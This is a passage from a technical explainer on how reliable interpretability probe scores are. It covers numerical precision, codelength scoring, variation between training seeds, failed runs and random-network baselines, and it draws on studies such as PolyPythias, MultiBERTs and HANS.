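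When the probes read the last token (word or word fragment) of the input text, these changes hardly mattered. Accuracy stayed the same in 74 percent of 1,392 comparisons and changed by 0.04 points on average. The largest change was 0.47 points, or five of the 1,066 film reviews in the test set. Only 0.076 percent of verdicts changed. With float32 and a new batch size, none of 201,960 verdicts changed, including those on text that the models generated. Training the probes on a different format changed their accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

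Probes that read generated text were less stable. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first generated token for 2.1 percent of inputs, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the inputs had different tokens in the two runs. A rounding error had changed the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, and the model then continued from a different text. Across all the changes of batch size and format, 12.9 percent of the probes' verdicts at the twentieth token changed where the generated texts had diverged, compared with 0.15 percent where the tokens matched. Accuracy at generated tokens moved by up to 2.35 points, but most of the changed verdicts did not affect it because about as many flipped in one direction as in the other. Researchers comparing two extractions should therefore count the verdicts that differ as well as compare the accuracies.

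The study used only one seed per probe, so, as its author acknowledges, the 0.47 points can't be compared with the spread over probe seeds. Its two tasks are also fairly easy, and probes with more borderline cases might be more sensitive. Still, the typical effect on input text is far smaller than half a point, and a researcher can avoid most of it by extracting both models' activations with the same hardware, batch size and number format. If a small gap matters, she can repeat the extraction in float32.

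She should also check that every activation is finite. Float16 can't represent values above 65,504, and Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed in every layer the study examined except the earliest, so the study had to discard all its float16 results for that model. Small rounding differences matter more when the test set is tiny. *Encoded but Not Decoded* used float16 on a single graphics processor and warns that other hardware could change the outcome of near-ties. With 48 sentences, one such change moves the score by 2.1 points.

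### Codelength as a steadier score

Voita and Titov responded to the unstable ranking of ELMo's layers by changing the score. They imagine that Alice has activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The more easily a probe can learn the labels from the activations, the fewer bits she needs. Their *online code* for sending the labels requires only an ordinary probe. For parts of speech, with 950,028 labelled training words and 45 possible labels, it works as follows.

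1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its seed and the way to train it. They divide the data into 11 blocks. The first holds 0.1 percent of the words, and each later block roughly doubles the total covered so far, until the last one completes the dataset.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe. One of 45 equally likely labels costs log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits, so the first 950 labels cost about 5,200 bits.
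3. Both train the same probe on the first block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the second. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. That is 0.014 bits if *p* is 0.99, 1 bit if it is 0.5 and 6.6 bits if it is 0.01.
4. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice encodes the next block. They continue until a probe trained on half the data encodes the other half.

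Adding up the costs gives the codelength:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their activations)

Here K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of words up to the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ words assigns to the labels of the next block. The sum runs from i = 1 to 10. Alice doesn't have to send the probe, because Bob can train an identical one. The total number of bits still reflects how hard it is to find a good probe, because a probe with few training examples predicts the early blocks badly and their labels take more bits.

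The codelength was 96 kilobits for layer 1 of ELMo and 115 for layer 2, or roughly 0.10 and 0.12 bits per label. It differed clearly between the layers across the five seeds that had produced contradictory accuracies. Across the ten versions of the probe, it ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits for layer 1 and from 107 to 116 for layer 2. A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights directly, gave 85 kilobits for layer 1 and 103 for layer 2.

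One likely reason for this stability is that an accuracy score counts a borderline word as entirely right or wrong, while the number of bits needed to encode its label changes smoothly with the probability the probe gives that label. The code also covers nearly a million words instead of 56,684. But codelength also depends on how quickly a probe learns from the activations, so layer 1 can have the shorter code even if probes on both layers are equally accurate once trained on all the data.

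Voita and Titov regard this as an advantage, and one of their tests strongly supports their view. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which a probe can learn only by memorising the vocabulary. On ELMo's layer 0, the probe scored 96.3 percent on the random labels and 93.7 percent on the real ones. But the codelength was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones, so the real labels were much easier to learn. In another experiment, they randomised all of ELMo's weights above layer 0. Accuracy on parts of speech at layer 1 dropped only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, while the codelength rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

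All five seeds in the stability test were probe seeds, and every probe used activations from the same released ELMo. The released model's codelengths would have been just as steady across probe seeds even if another training run of ELMo had produced a layer 2 with the shorter code.

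## Measuring the noise from training the model again

Measuring how much a probe score depends on the training seed requires training the model several times with different seeds. This is simple but takes a lot of compute.

1. Train the recipe several times, changing only the training seed. The seed should set both the initial weights and the order of the data, because anyone who uses the recipe again will draw both afresh.
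2. Take the checkpoint at the same training step of every run. Extract activations for the same inputs, with the same batch size and number format.
3. At each layer, fit new probes to each run, using the same settings, training examples and test examples throughout. Average over several probe seeds, so that each run has one score per layer.
4. At each layer, calculate the standard deviation of the runs' scores:

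s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1))

Here xᵢ is the score of run i at that layer, x̄ is the average over runs and n is the number of runs. In the earlier notation, s² estimates σₛ² + σₚ²/nₚ + σₛₓ²/nₓ. These terms are the variances from real differences between runs, the remaining probe noise, and each run's luck with borderline test examples. If two recipes are equally noisy and the researcher has one run of each, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s.

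She should also save which test examples each probe got right, because Jordan's estimate of the real differences between runs requires it.

### How much three or five runs can tell

Like the spread over a few probe seeds, a standard deviation from a few runs is very uncertain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the true value runs from

s × √((n − 1)/χ²ₕ) to s × √((n − 1)/χ²ₗ)

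where a chi-square variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below χ²ₗ 2.5 percent of the time and above χ²ₕ 2.5 percent of the time. The table gives the limits as multiples of s.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 1.4 |

Suppose five runs give a standard deviation of 0.2 points at layer 3. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57. A half-point gap between two single runs would be 2.9 standard deviations of the difference if the true value is 0.12, but only 0.6 if it is 0.57.

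Small samples also tend to underestimate the noise. With three runs, the estimate falls below the true value 63 percent of the time, and below half the true value 22 percent of the time. A researcher who finds little noise across three runs may have drawn three similar runs by chance.

Pooling helps if several recipes are about equally noisy. Averaging the variances of two recipes with five runs each narrows the limits to 0.68 and 1.9. Pooling layers from the same runs helps much less, because a run that scores well at layer 3 will often score well at layer 4 too.

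### Fifty language models

PolyPythias is the largest set of retrained language models with published probing results. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, ten times each, on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. They published 154 checkpoints from every run.

They probed for seven properties: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies between words, named entities, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), semantic tags, sentiment and topic. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections for each label and averages over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. They also measured codelength, as a fraction of the codelength for the same network before training.

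The probe scores rose steeply between about step 1,000 and step 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then levelled off for most tasks. Runs with different seeds followed similar curves. But van der Wal and colleagues show the standard deviation over seeds only as a shaded band around each curve and give no numbers for it. Their results are good evidence that the training seed rarely changes the overall pattern, but we can't tell from them whether a gap of half a point is within the noise.

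The design of the probe also limits what these results say about a single layer. Instead of probing each layer separately, van der Wal and colleagues gave the probe a weighted sum of all the layers,

h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

where hₗ is a token's activation vector at layer l, and the probe learns the weights α together with its own. Suppose that one run encodes parts of speech most clearly at layer 3 and another at layer 4. The probe can put more weight on layer 3 in the first case and on layer 4 in the second, and the two runs may get the same score. Their layer curves would still differ at both layers. A researcher interested in one layer would have to go back to the published checkpoints and probe it directly.

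Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Subspace Chronicles* and applied it to nine tasks and five training seeds of BERT, mostly using the MultiBERTs checkpoints. They fitted 2,610 probes and found "only minor differences" in performance between seeds. Semantic tagging varied more than the other tasks, which they attribute to its many small classes. A few examples of a rare label can change the overall macro-F1 score.

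Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared the directions in activation space that the probes used. An angle of 0 degrees between two probes means they use the same directions, and 90 degrees means they share none. The angle between probes from different seeds was consistently above 80 degrees. The runs carried about the same amount of information about each property, but in almost entirely different directions, so a probe fitted to one run will usually fail on another.

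Runs with similar scores can also disagree about individual examples. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that different runs of a model gave to multiple-choice questions at the end of training. Agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the runs were usually about equally accurate. Jordan found a similar pattern in image classifiers.

### Runs that go wrong

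In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, those with seeds 3 and 4, training loss spiked and benchmark accuracy dropped suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues found these runs by standardising the final accuracies on four benchmarks within each model size and looking for runs more than two standard deviations from the average. None of the other 48 runs met this criterion.

Van der Wal and colleagues then summarised the weights of each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and variance, and fitted a model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five phases. The two runs left the usual sequence of phases long before their accuracy fell. But they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably from its phases, so the method would save little computing time. The researchers identified the two runs from accuracy, loss and weights,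 and did not report separate probe scores for them.

Failures like these make the noise scale hard to estimate from a few runs. If one run in five fails, as at this model size, three runs will include no failures about half the time, and five runs about a third of the time. When no run fails, the researcher will underestimate the noise. If one does fail, it will dominate the standard deviation, which will then describe neither the usual small variation nor the occasional collapse, so she should also plot every run's layer curve.

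The two-standard-deviation rule can't detect a failed run in a small sample, however bad the run is. An extreme score inflates the standard deviation, so no run among n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average. That limit is 1.15 for three runs and 1.79 for five. Even among ten runs, the rule misses two equally bad ones if the other eight have identical scores, because the two low scores lie only 1.9 standard deviations from the average. The training loss is a better guide because it doesn't require comparing the run with the others.

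A researcher can justify leaving out failed runs if she sets the criterion beforehand, bases it on the training loss instead of the probe scores, and applies it to both recipes. Her conclusion then covers only runs that train successfully.

### Retraining compared with refitting the probe

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) measured the noise from both the training seed and the probe seed. They trained transformers with eight layers and about 25 million parameters to predict the next move in Othello or in one of three simplified versions of the game. They trained others of the same size to predict the next frame in Rayworld, an artificial scene in which two discs move and a fan of rays records what is visible. The probes read the state of the board in the game models and the positions and velocities of the discs in the Rayworld models.

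Their score, which they call Probe Skill, is

1 − (error of the probe)/(error of a predictor that ignores the model)

For Othello, the second predictor always guesses the most common state of each square. A score of 0.975 means the probe makes 2.5 percent as many errors as this predictor. For the positions and velocities in Rayworld, the score uses squared error.

Brodjian and colleagues trained every version with three seeds. The table gives the linear probe's score in the main run, then standard deviations over the three seeds. The probe with one hidden layer is nonlinear. The last column is for a different measurement on the same models, described below.

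| Trained on | Linear probe score | SD, linear probe | SD, probe with hidden layer | SD, edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Othello, looser placement | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Othello, looser placement, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.422 |
| Othello, no flipping | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
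| Rayworld, 128 rays, vanishing discs | 0.907 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays, large discs | 0.914 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Rayworld, 16 rays | 0.892 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

No probe score had a standard deviation above 0.004. Brodjian and colleagues also kept the model fixed and refitted only the linear probe with six to ten seeds, which changed its initial weights and the held-out split. The score then moved by at most 0.0007.

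The largest standard deviations for retraining and refitting come from different models, so their ratio of about six doesn't show how much noisier retraining is. The 0.004 for retraining is from Rayworld with large discs, where the probe was not refitted. On standard Othello, where the model was retrained and the probe was also refitted, the standard deviation over training seeds was 0.003, at least four times the effect of refitting. The probe was also refitted for Othello with looser placement and for a version of the 8-ray task that sorts positions into bins. For both, the standard deviation over training seeds rounds to 0.000, so it may have been no larger than the effect of refitting.

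Three seeds are too few to estimate the noise in any single row well, but pooling the ten rows gives a better estimate. If all ten recipes are about equally noisy, the pooled standard deviation for the linear probe is about 0.002, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.0016 to 0.0031. The gap between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.003. A gap of 0.005, or half a point, would be about 1.7 standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A few more runs per recipe could show whether such a gap is real.

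On Rayworld, the nonlinear probes varied less between training runs than the linear ones. The trained models probably contain nearly the same information about the discs but differ slightly in how much of it a linear probe can read. A linear probe may therefore be noisier for measuring small gaps, even though it is easier to fit reproducibly.

These results also help judge the 1.5-point gap at layer 1 between Li and colleagues' two Othello-GPT networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. For a similar network trained on random games, Brodjian and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.002 for the nonlinear probe, which corresponds to at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. If that applied to both of Li and colleagues' networks at layer 1, the gap would be more than five standard deviations. But the upper limit for a standard deviation estimated from three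 seeds is 6.3 times the estimate, and at that limit the gap would be less than one standard deviation. Training may also be noisier on championship games because there are fewer of them. The gap is probably real, but two or three more networks of each kind would make the evidence much stronger.

Brodjian and colleagues scored each run at its best layer, so the table does not give the noise at a fixed layer. Taking the best layer can hide variation, since a run that does badly at one layer may do well at the next. It can also create variation if the chosen layer differs from run to run. The edit scores in the last column show how much such choices can affect the results.

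Brodjian and colleagues computed an edit score by changing the activations to represent a different board or scene, then checking whether the model's prediction changed accordingly. The score runs from −1 to 1. For each seed, they chose the layer and other settings that worked best. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.034 where the method worked, but where it failed, the best settings often differed between seeds. For a second editing method, on the two Othello versions with looser placement, the standard deviations were 0.245 and 0.196, and both fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 when the settings were kept fixed. The value of 0.422 in the table fell only to 0.32. When a claim concerns layer 3, the researcher should therefore fix the layer and all other settings before comparing the runs.

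### A fine-tuned model with one bad seed in three

The noise can be much larger in a benchmark score, which depends on the answers a model writes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The team trained one configuration three times with different seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the initial values of the small matrices that the fine-tuning method adds.

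| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The overall scores from the three seeds have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the 95 percent interval for that standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The paper reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95 percent margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The variation from training would then be about 2.5 times as large, somewhat more than the paper's factor of two, though the ratio is rough with only three seeds.

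The team estimates that with this much noise it would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. It didn't have the resources for either. The seed check took few resources and overturned five conclusions the team had already written down.

The value of 4.4 points doesn't apply to probes. Much of the drop with seed 43 coincided with failures to write the answer in the requested form, which probing doesn't require. In the logic questions, the model had to label statements as true, false or unknown. One change of seed cut the share of true statements it labelled correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 percent because it mostly answered "unknown". The paper interprets this as a shift in the model's default answer, not a loss of ability. Fitting a probe sets a new boundary between labels, which could compensate for such a shift.

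The same three models barely differed on other measurements. All three reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long.

### Initial weights or data order

The procedure above changes the initial weights and the data order together, but researchers have disagreed about which matters more. Jordan lists several conflicting results. Fort and colleagues (2019) found that data order had less effect than the initial weights when training steps were smaller than ideal. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the initial weights reduced how much the runs' predictions disagreed, while fixing the data order had no effect. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order mattered more.

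Summers and Dinneen offered a way to reconcile such findings. They found that changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between runs as changing everything. When Jordan repeated their experiment, the result depended on how long the networks trained.

The results in *Pre-training under infinite compute* also suggest that the effects of changing the initial weights and the data order don't add. For its models with 300 million parameters, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both changed, only slightly more than when either changed alone. But with five models in each group, the 95 percent interval around 0.0082 runs from 0.0049 to 0.024, so these figures alone can't rule out that the effects add.

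A second experiment in the same paper supports this conclusion. The researchers averaged the predictions of several models, which helps only if the models make different errors. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of changing both, and changing the data order helped slightly more.

If the effects don't add, a researcher can't estimate the total noise by measuring each source separately and adding up the variances. In this example, this method would overstate the standard deviation by more than a quarter. She should instead vary all the sources at once and measure the total noise directly.

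She also has to change the seed at the very start of training. Kwok and colleagues found that early in training, a disturbance 0.01 percent the size of the initial weights was enough to make two copies of a network reach separate solutions. This sensitivity dropped rapidly within the first 2 percent of training. After the halfway point, only disturbances about 10 percent the size of the initial weights had this effect.

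A researcher might save computing time by training a model halfway once and then continuing it several times with different data orders. But the runs would share the first half of training, when small differences matter most, so their probe scores would probably vary too little. Fine-tuning one released model with several seeds has a similar limitation, because the spread in scores leaves out variation from pretraining.

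Kwok and colleagues also found that larger batches, wider networks and a gradual increase in step size at the start made training more stable, while the Adam optimiser and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made it less stable. Even the best combination did not remove the instability at the start of training. If two training recipes differ in any of these settings, the researcher should measure the noise of each separately instead of assuming it is the same for both.

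Kwok and colleagues compared solutions by their weights, loss and activations, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* compared them by loss. Neither shows directly how much each random choice changes a probe score. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues came closer by repeating the early training of BERT from the original initial weights with slightly different text. The angle between probes on the original and repeated models was around 60 degrees, compared with more than 80 degrees for models trained from different seeds. The initial weights apparently help determine which directions encode a property, even though the choice of directions has little effect on the score.

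In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues released three runs at 160 million parameters in which only the data order changed and three in which only the initial weights changed. Comparing the two sets would directly test whether one source adds more noise than the other, but three runs of each kind could reveal only a large difference.

### Different scores from the same runs

A set of runs can have very little noise on one test and a lot on another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier.

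They scored the runs on new examples from MNLI, the fine-tuning dataset, and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that test how well a model handles syntax. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the 100 runs.

| Test | Example | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | varied | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, passives | "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies that the tourists supported the authors | 99% | 100% |
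| HANS, conjunctions | "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" implies that the secretaries saw the actors | 72% | 92% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% |

On MNLI, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the examples on average, and all 100 runs got the same 66 percent of the examples right. These results alone don't show that some of the runs could not tell who visited whom in a sentence.

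The likely reason is that two ways of doing the task fit the training data almost equally well, so the seed can determine how much a run relies on each. A model can do well on MNLI by using syntax more carefully, or by assuming that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there. This shortcut gives the right answer for the passives and conjunctions in the table, but the wrong one when subject and object change places. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggest that training has many equally attractive solutions.

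These tests measure the model's answers, and a probe might still find information about subjects and objects in every run. But by the same reasoning, a researcher should probably expect more noise when probing for a property that the model hardly needs for its training task. A small spread for parts of speech is weak evidence that the spread will also be small for a subtler property.

Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, found a similar contrast when they pretrained the smaller and larger BERT models five times each and tested them for social stereotypes. One test, CrowS-Pairs, uses 1,508 pairs of sentences and reports the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the more stereotypical sentence as more likely. A neutral model would score 50.

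The smaller model scored 57.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points across seeds. On the 105 pairs about religion, the standard deviation was 8.0 points. But when Aribandi and colleagues fine-tuned the same five checkpoints to classify film reviews, the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.3 points.

The small number of pairs can't explain all of this variation. Suppose the five models had the same underlying preference and differed only in how they happened to judge each pair, independently of the other pairs. The standard deviation of the full score could then be at most √(0.571 × 0.429/1,508), or 1.3 points. Even the lower limit for five runs, 0.60 × 2.8 = 1.7 points, is higher. The pretraining seed therefore seems to have changed the preference itself. On StereoSet, a similar test with 4,226 examples, the standard deviation was 0.7 points, below the maximum of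 0.76 calculated in the same way, so chance on individual examples could account for all of the variation.

A third test compared the angles between the activation vectors of different sentences, without fitting a classifier. Its results often changed sign from one seed to the next, so two runs of the same training procedure could lead to opposite conclusions. Aribandi and colleagues point out that BERT's training rewards accurate predictions and places no direct constraint on how its vectors are oriented. A probe is less affected because the researcher fits it separately to each run's vectors.

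They advise practitioners to limit conclusions from a single diagnostic result to the checkpoint they tested. A researcher who wants to draw broader conclusions has to measure the noise with the same probe, property, layer and test set as the gap. Using the 0.3 points from the film reviews to judge a difference on CrowS-Pairs, for example, would underestimate the noise by a factor of nine.

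## Reading a small gap at an early layer

A gap at layer 3 is usually smaller than a gap at layer 8. In Li and colleagues' comparison of two Othello-GPT networks, the gap grew from 1.5 points at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 7. Early gaps are smaller partly because the two networks have had only a few layers in which to diverge. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, starts with a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding, and each layer adds an update to it. After two or three layers, the activations still resemble the embeddings.

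For many properties, a probe needs little more than the word embeddings. "Excellent" usually makes a review favourable whatever surrounds it, and "furniture" is always a noun. A probe can learn such associations from any network that gives different words different vectors, so both models score well even at the first layers. This leaves little room for a gap. If one probe labels 97 percent of the examples correctly, another can't beat it by more than 3 points.

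Other properties depend on how words combine, and early layers have combined them only a little. Both models may then score near chance, which also keeps the gap small and makes it even harder to interpret. On 1,000 test examples with two equally common labels, the difference in accuracy between two probes that guess independently has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

### When accuracy stops changing

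*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* gives an example of scores near the ceiling. The study probed 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model. Each probe had to distinguish the two sentences in a pair. Some pairs differed in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted", and others in one adjective of praise or blame. In a third set, the difference depended on several words together, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him. The last set paired grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. For comparison, the study also trained a classifier that saw only which words a sentence contained.

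| Property | Classifier that sees only the words | Probe at step 36,000, average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 96.0% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 97.6% |
| Moral meaning of several words together | 63% | 76.9% |
| Grammaticality | 59% | 77.4% |

The probes come close to the ceiling on the two properties that can largely be predicted from the words alone. For morally loaded words, average accuracy reached 94 percent by step 4,000 and then stayed around 95 at both early and late layers. The model kept learning for another 32,000 steps, but accuracy was already too close to the ceiling to reflect much of it. Two different models would probably also score almost the same on this property.

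The study proposes an additional score called *fragility*. It takes the probe already fitted to a layer, adds random noise to the test activations, and increases the noise until accuracy drops below 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. The critical noise of a layer is

σ* = the smallest σ for which accuracy on *h* + ε is below 0.6

where *h* is the activation vector and each component of ε comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The study tried values of σ from 0.1 to 10, and in some analyses up to 100. A layer with low critical noise is fragile. High critical noise can mean that most examples lie far from the probe's boundary, or that many directions in the activations carry the same information.

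Fragility can distinguish models that have nearly the same probe accuracy. The study fine-tuned three copies of an early OLMo-2 checkpoint, one on folk tales, one on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on texts by Darwin. At their best layers, the probes for morally loaded words scored 74.0, 75.0 and 75.0 percent. The test set appears to have had 96 sentences, in which case the difference is one sentence. But the average critical noise was 7.38 for the folk tales, 5.63 for the moral statements and 6.94 for Darwin.

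Differences in activation size complicate such comparisons, especially at early layers. In OLMo-2, the typical activation was 0.13 in the early layers and about 1.0 in the late ones, so noise of 0.3 is more than twice the typical activation in an early layer but only about a third of it in a late one. At step 36,000, late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as early layers. When the study rescaled every layer's activations to the same typical size, the ratio was only about 2.

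Activation size can also differ between models at the same layer. The activations of the model trained on moral statements were about 10 percent smaller than those of the other two. In a reanalysis with a more precise estimate of critical noise, rescaling removed about two-thirds of the difference between this model and the one trained on folk tales. The remaining difference was 0.44 (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.91).

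That interval only just excludes zero, and it leaves out seed noise because the study didn't repeat the fine-tuning with other seeds. Critical noise can vary a lot even when the model stays the same. For the pairs that required combining several words, it averaged 4.31 at step 6,000, with a standard deviation of 1.57 over four data splits. By step 36,000 the standard deviation had fallen to 0.12. A researcher who replaces accuracy with fragility therefore has to measure again how much the new score varies.

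### The random-network baseline

If a probe relies on word identity, it should also succeed on an untrained network. A researcher can check this by fitting the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The probe's score on this network is the *random-network baseline*.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper's equivalent of the salmon is a BERT model with random weights. A linear probe could still predict the sentiment of 300 film reviews better than chance from this model's activations, averaged over the words of each review.

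The test works as follows for a probe at one layer.

1. Fit the probe to the trained network and record its test accuracy, T.
2. Give the network new random weights B times, fit the same kind of probe each time, and record the accuracies T₁ to T_B.
3. Calculate

p = (1 + number of untrained networks with Tᵢ ≥ T)/(B + 1)

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level for any number of random networks. The paper used 100 random, untrained networks (B = 100), so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01. A trained layer passed at the 5 percent level only if at most four of these networks matched or beat it.

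No layer of the trained BERT passed the test for sentiment, and only the middle layers passed it for parts of speech. The test therefore could not distinguish the early layers of a trained BERT from those of a network with random weights. According to the paper, this is because a probe can read the labels from the token embeddings. A random vector identifies a word as well as a learned one, and a probe can memorise which label goes with which vector, as Voita and Titov's probes did with random parts of speech. The paper shows the size of BERT's advantage over the baseline only in a chart, without exact numbers.

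A third test, on spatial information, gave a clearer result. In the untrained network, a linear fit got worse with depth and explained about 38 percent of the variance at the last layer. In the trained network, the fit improved slightly with depth, and by the final layers the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the baseline.

BERT may still learn something about sentiment despite this result. An accuracy of 70 percent on 300 texts has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the test could easily miss a modest advantage. The baseline also depends on the property and the dataset. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* reports that OLMo-2 averaged only 58.6 percent on morally loaded words before training. Guessing would give 50 percent, so most of the trained model's 45-point advantage over guessing came from training.

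Two models with the same architecture have the same untrained baseline, so subtracting it from both scores doesn't change the size or reliability of a half-point gap. It can change what the gap means, though. If neither model beats the baseline at layer 3, the gap is poor evidence that one of them has learned the property earlier in the network, because one model may simply preserve word identity a little better. If one model narrowly passes the test against the baseline and the other narrowly fails, that doesn't establish a difference between them either, because the test compares each model with untrained networks. The spread among untrained networks can't replace the spread among trained runs, since it leaves out variation from training.

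*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists a baseline that randomises the weights in only part of the network. This suits early layers well, because a researcher can keep the trained embeddings and randomise the layers above them. When Voita and Titov did this with ELMo, part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 fell by only 2.1 points, so the trained weights above the embeddings contributed little to that score.

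### Depth matters more than the seed

The layer usually affects a probe score much more than the training seed does, even if early layers add little. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) examined ten 12-layer BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They trained probes on all 120 sets of activations to judge the sentiment of a sentence from a film review and to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Accuracy depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed.

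Ding and colleagues mainly wanted to evaluate measures that compute a distance between two sets of activations without a probe. They needed to know how large a distance has to be to be meaningful, so they used the distance between models with different seeds as the threshold. Then they took the last layer of one BERT model and deleted its principal components, the independent directions along which activations vary, starting with those along which they vary least. They counted the deletion as detectable once the altered activations were further from the original than another seed's activations were.

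The table shows how much they had to delete for each of three measures. The probe's accuracy on sentiment was 80 percent before any deletion, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

| Measure | What it compares | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA (centered kernel alignment) | Which inputs each network treats as similar | 97% | 63% |
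| Orthogonal Procrustes | What remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis) | How strongly the best-matching directions in the two sets are correlated | about 55% | 75% |

The Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖B − RA‖² over all rotations and reflections R, where A and B contain the two networks' activations on the same inputs. By this measure, changing the seed moves the activations as far as a deletion that lowers probe accuracy by 10 points. By CKA, the equivalent deletion lowers it by 17 points. But changing the seed has only a weak effect on probe accuracy, so the distance between two runs' activations is a poor predictor of the difference between their probe scores.

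The distances do reflect large differences in accuracy. Ding and colleagues took the set of activations with the highest accuracy and measured the distance from it to each of the others. On the question task, the rank correlation between this distance and the difference in accuracy was 0.88 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.76 for PWCCA. PWCCA had the lowest correlation, probably because it is so sensitive to the seed.

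These results support claims about the shape of a layer curve. If accuracy rises by 20 or 30 points from the early to the late layers, another seed is unlikely to reverse that. The results offer much less support for a half-point gap between two models at layer 3. On a plot that runs from 50 to 80 percent, ten curves that differ by a point at every layer look almost the same, even though one point is twice the half-point gap. For probes, as with the detection threshold, a gap at layer 3 is noteworthy when it is larger than the differences that new seeds produce there.

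Ding and colleagues left early layers out of their deletion tests because those layers scored near chance, whereas early layers scored high for sentiment in OLMo-2. The sentences were different, but the way of collecting activations can also matter. A probe that reads the average over all words can use every word's embedding from the start, whereas a probe that reads a single summary token initially has no information about the sentence, because that token's embedding is the same in every sentence. A researcher should therefore check whether her own early layers are near the ceiling or near chance before interpreting a gap.

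### The case for less noise at early layers

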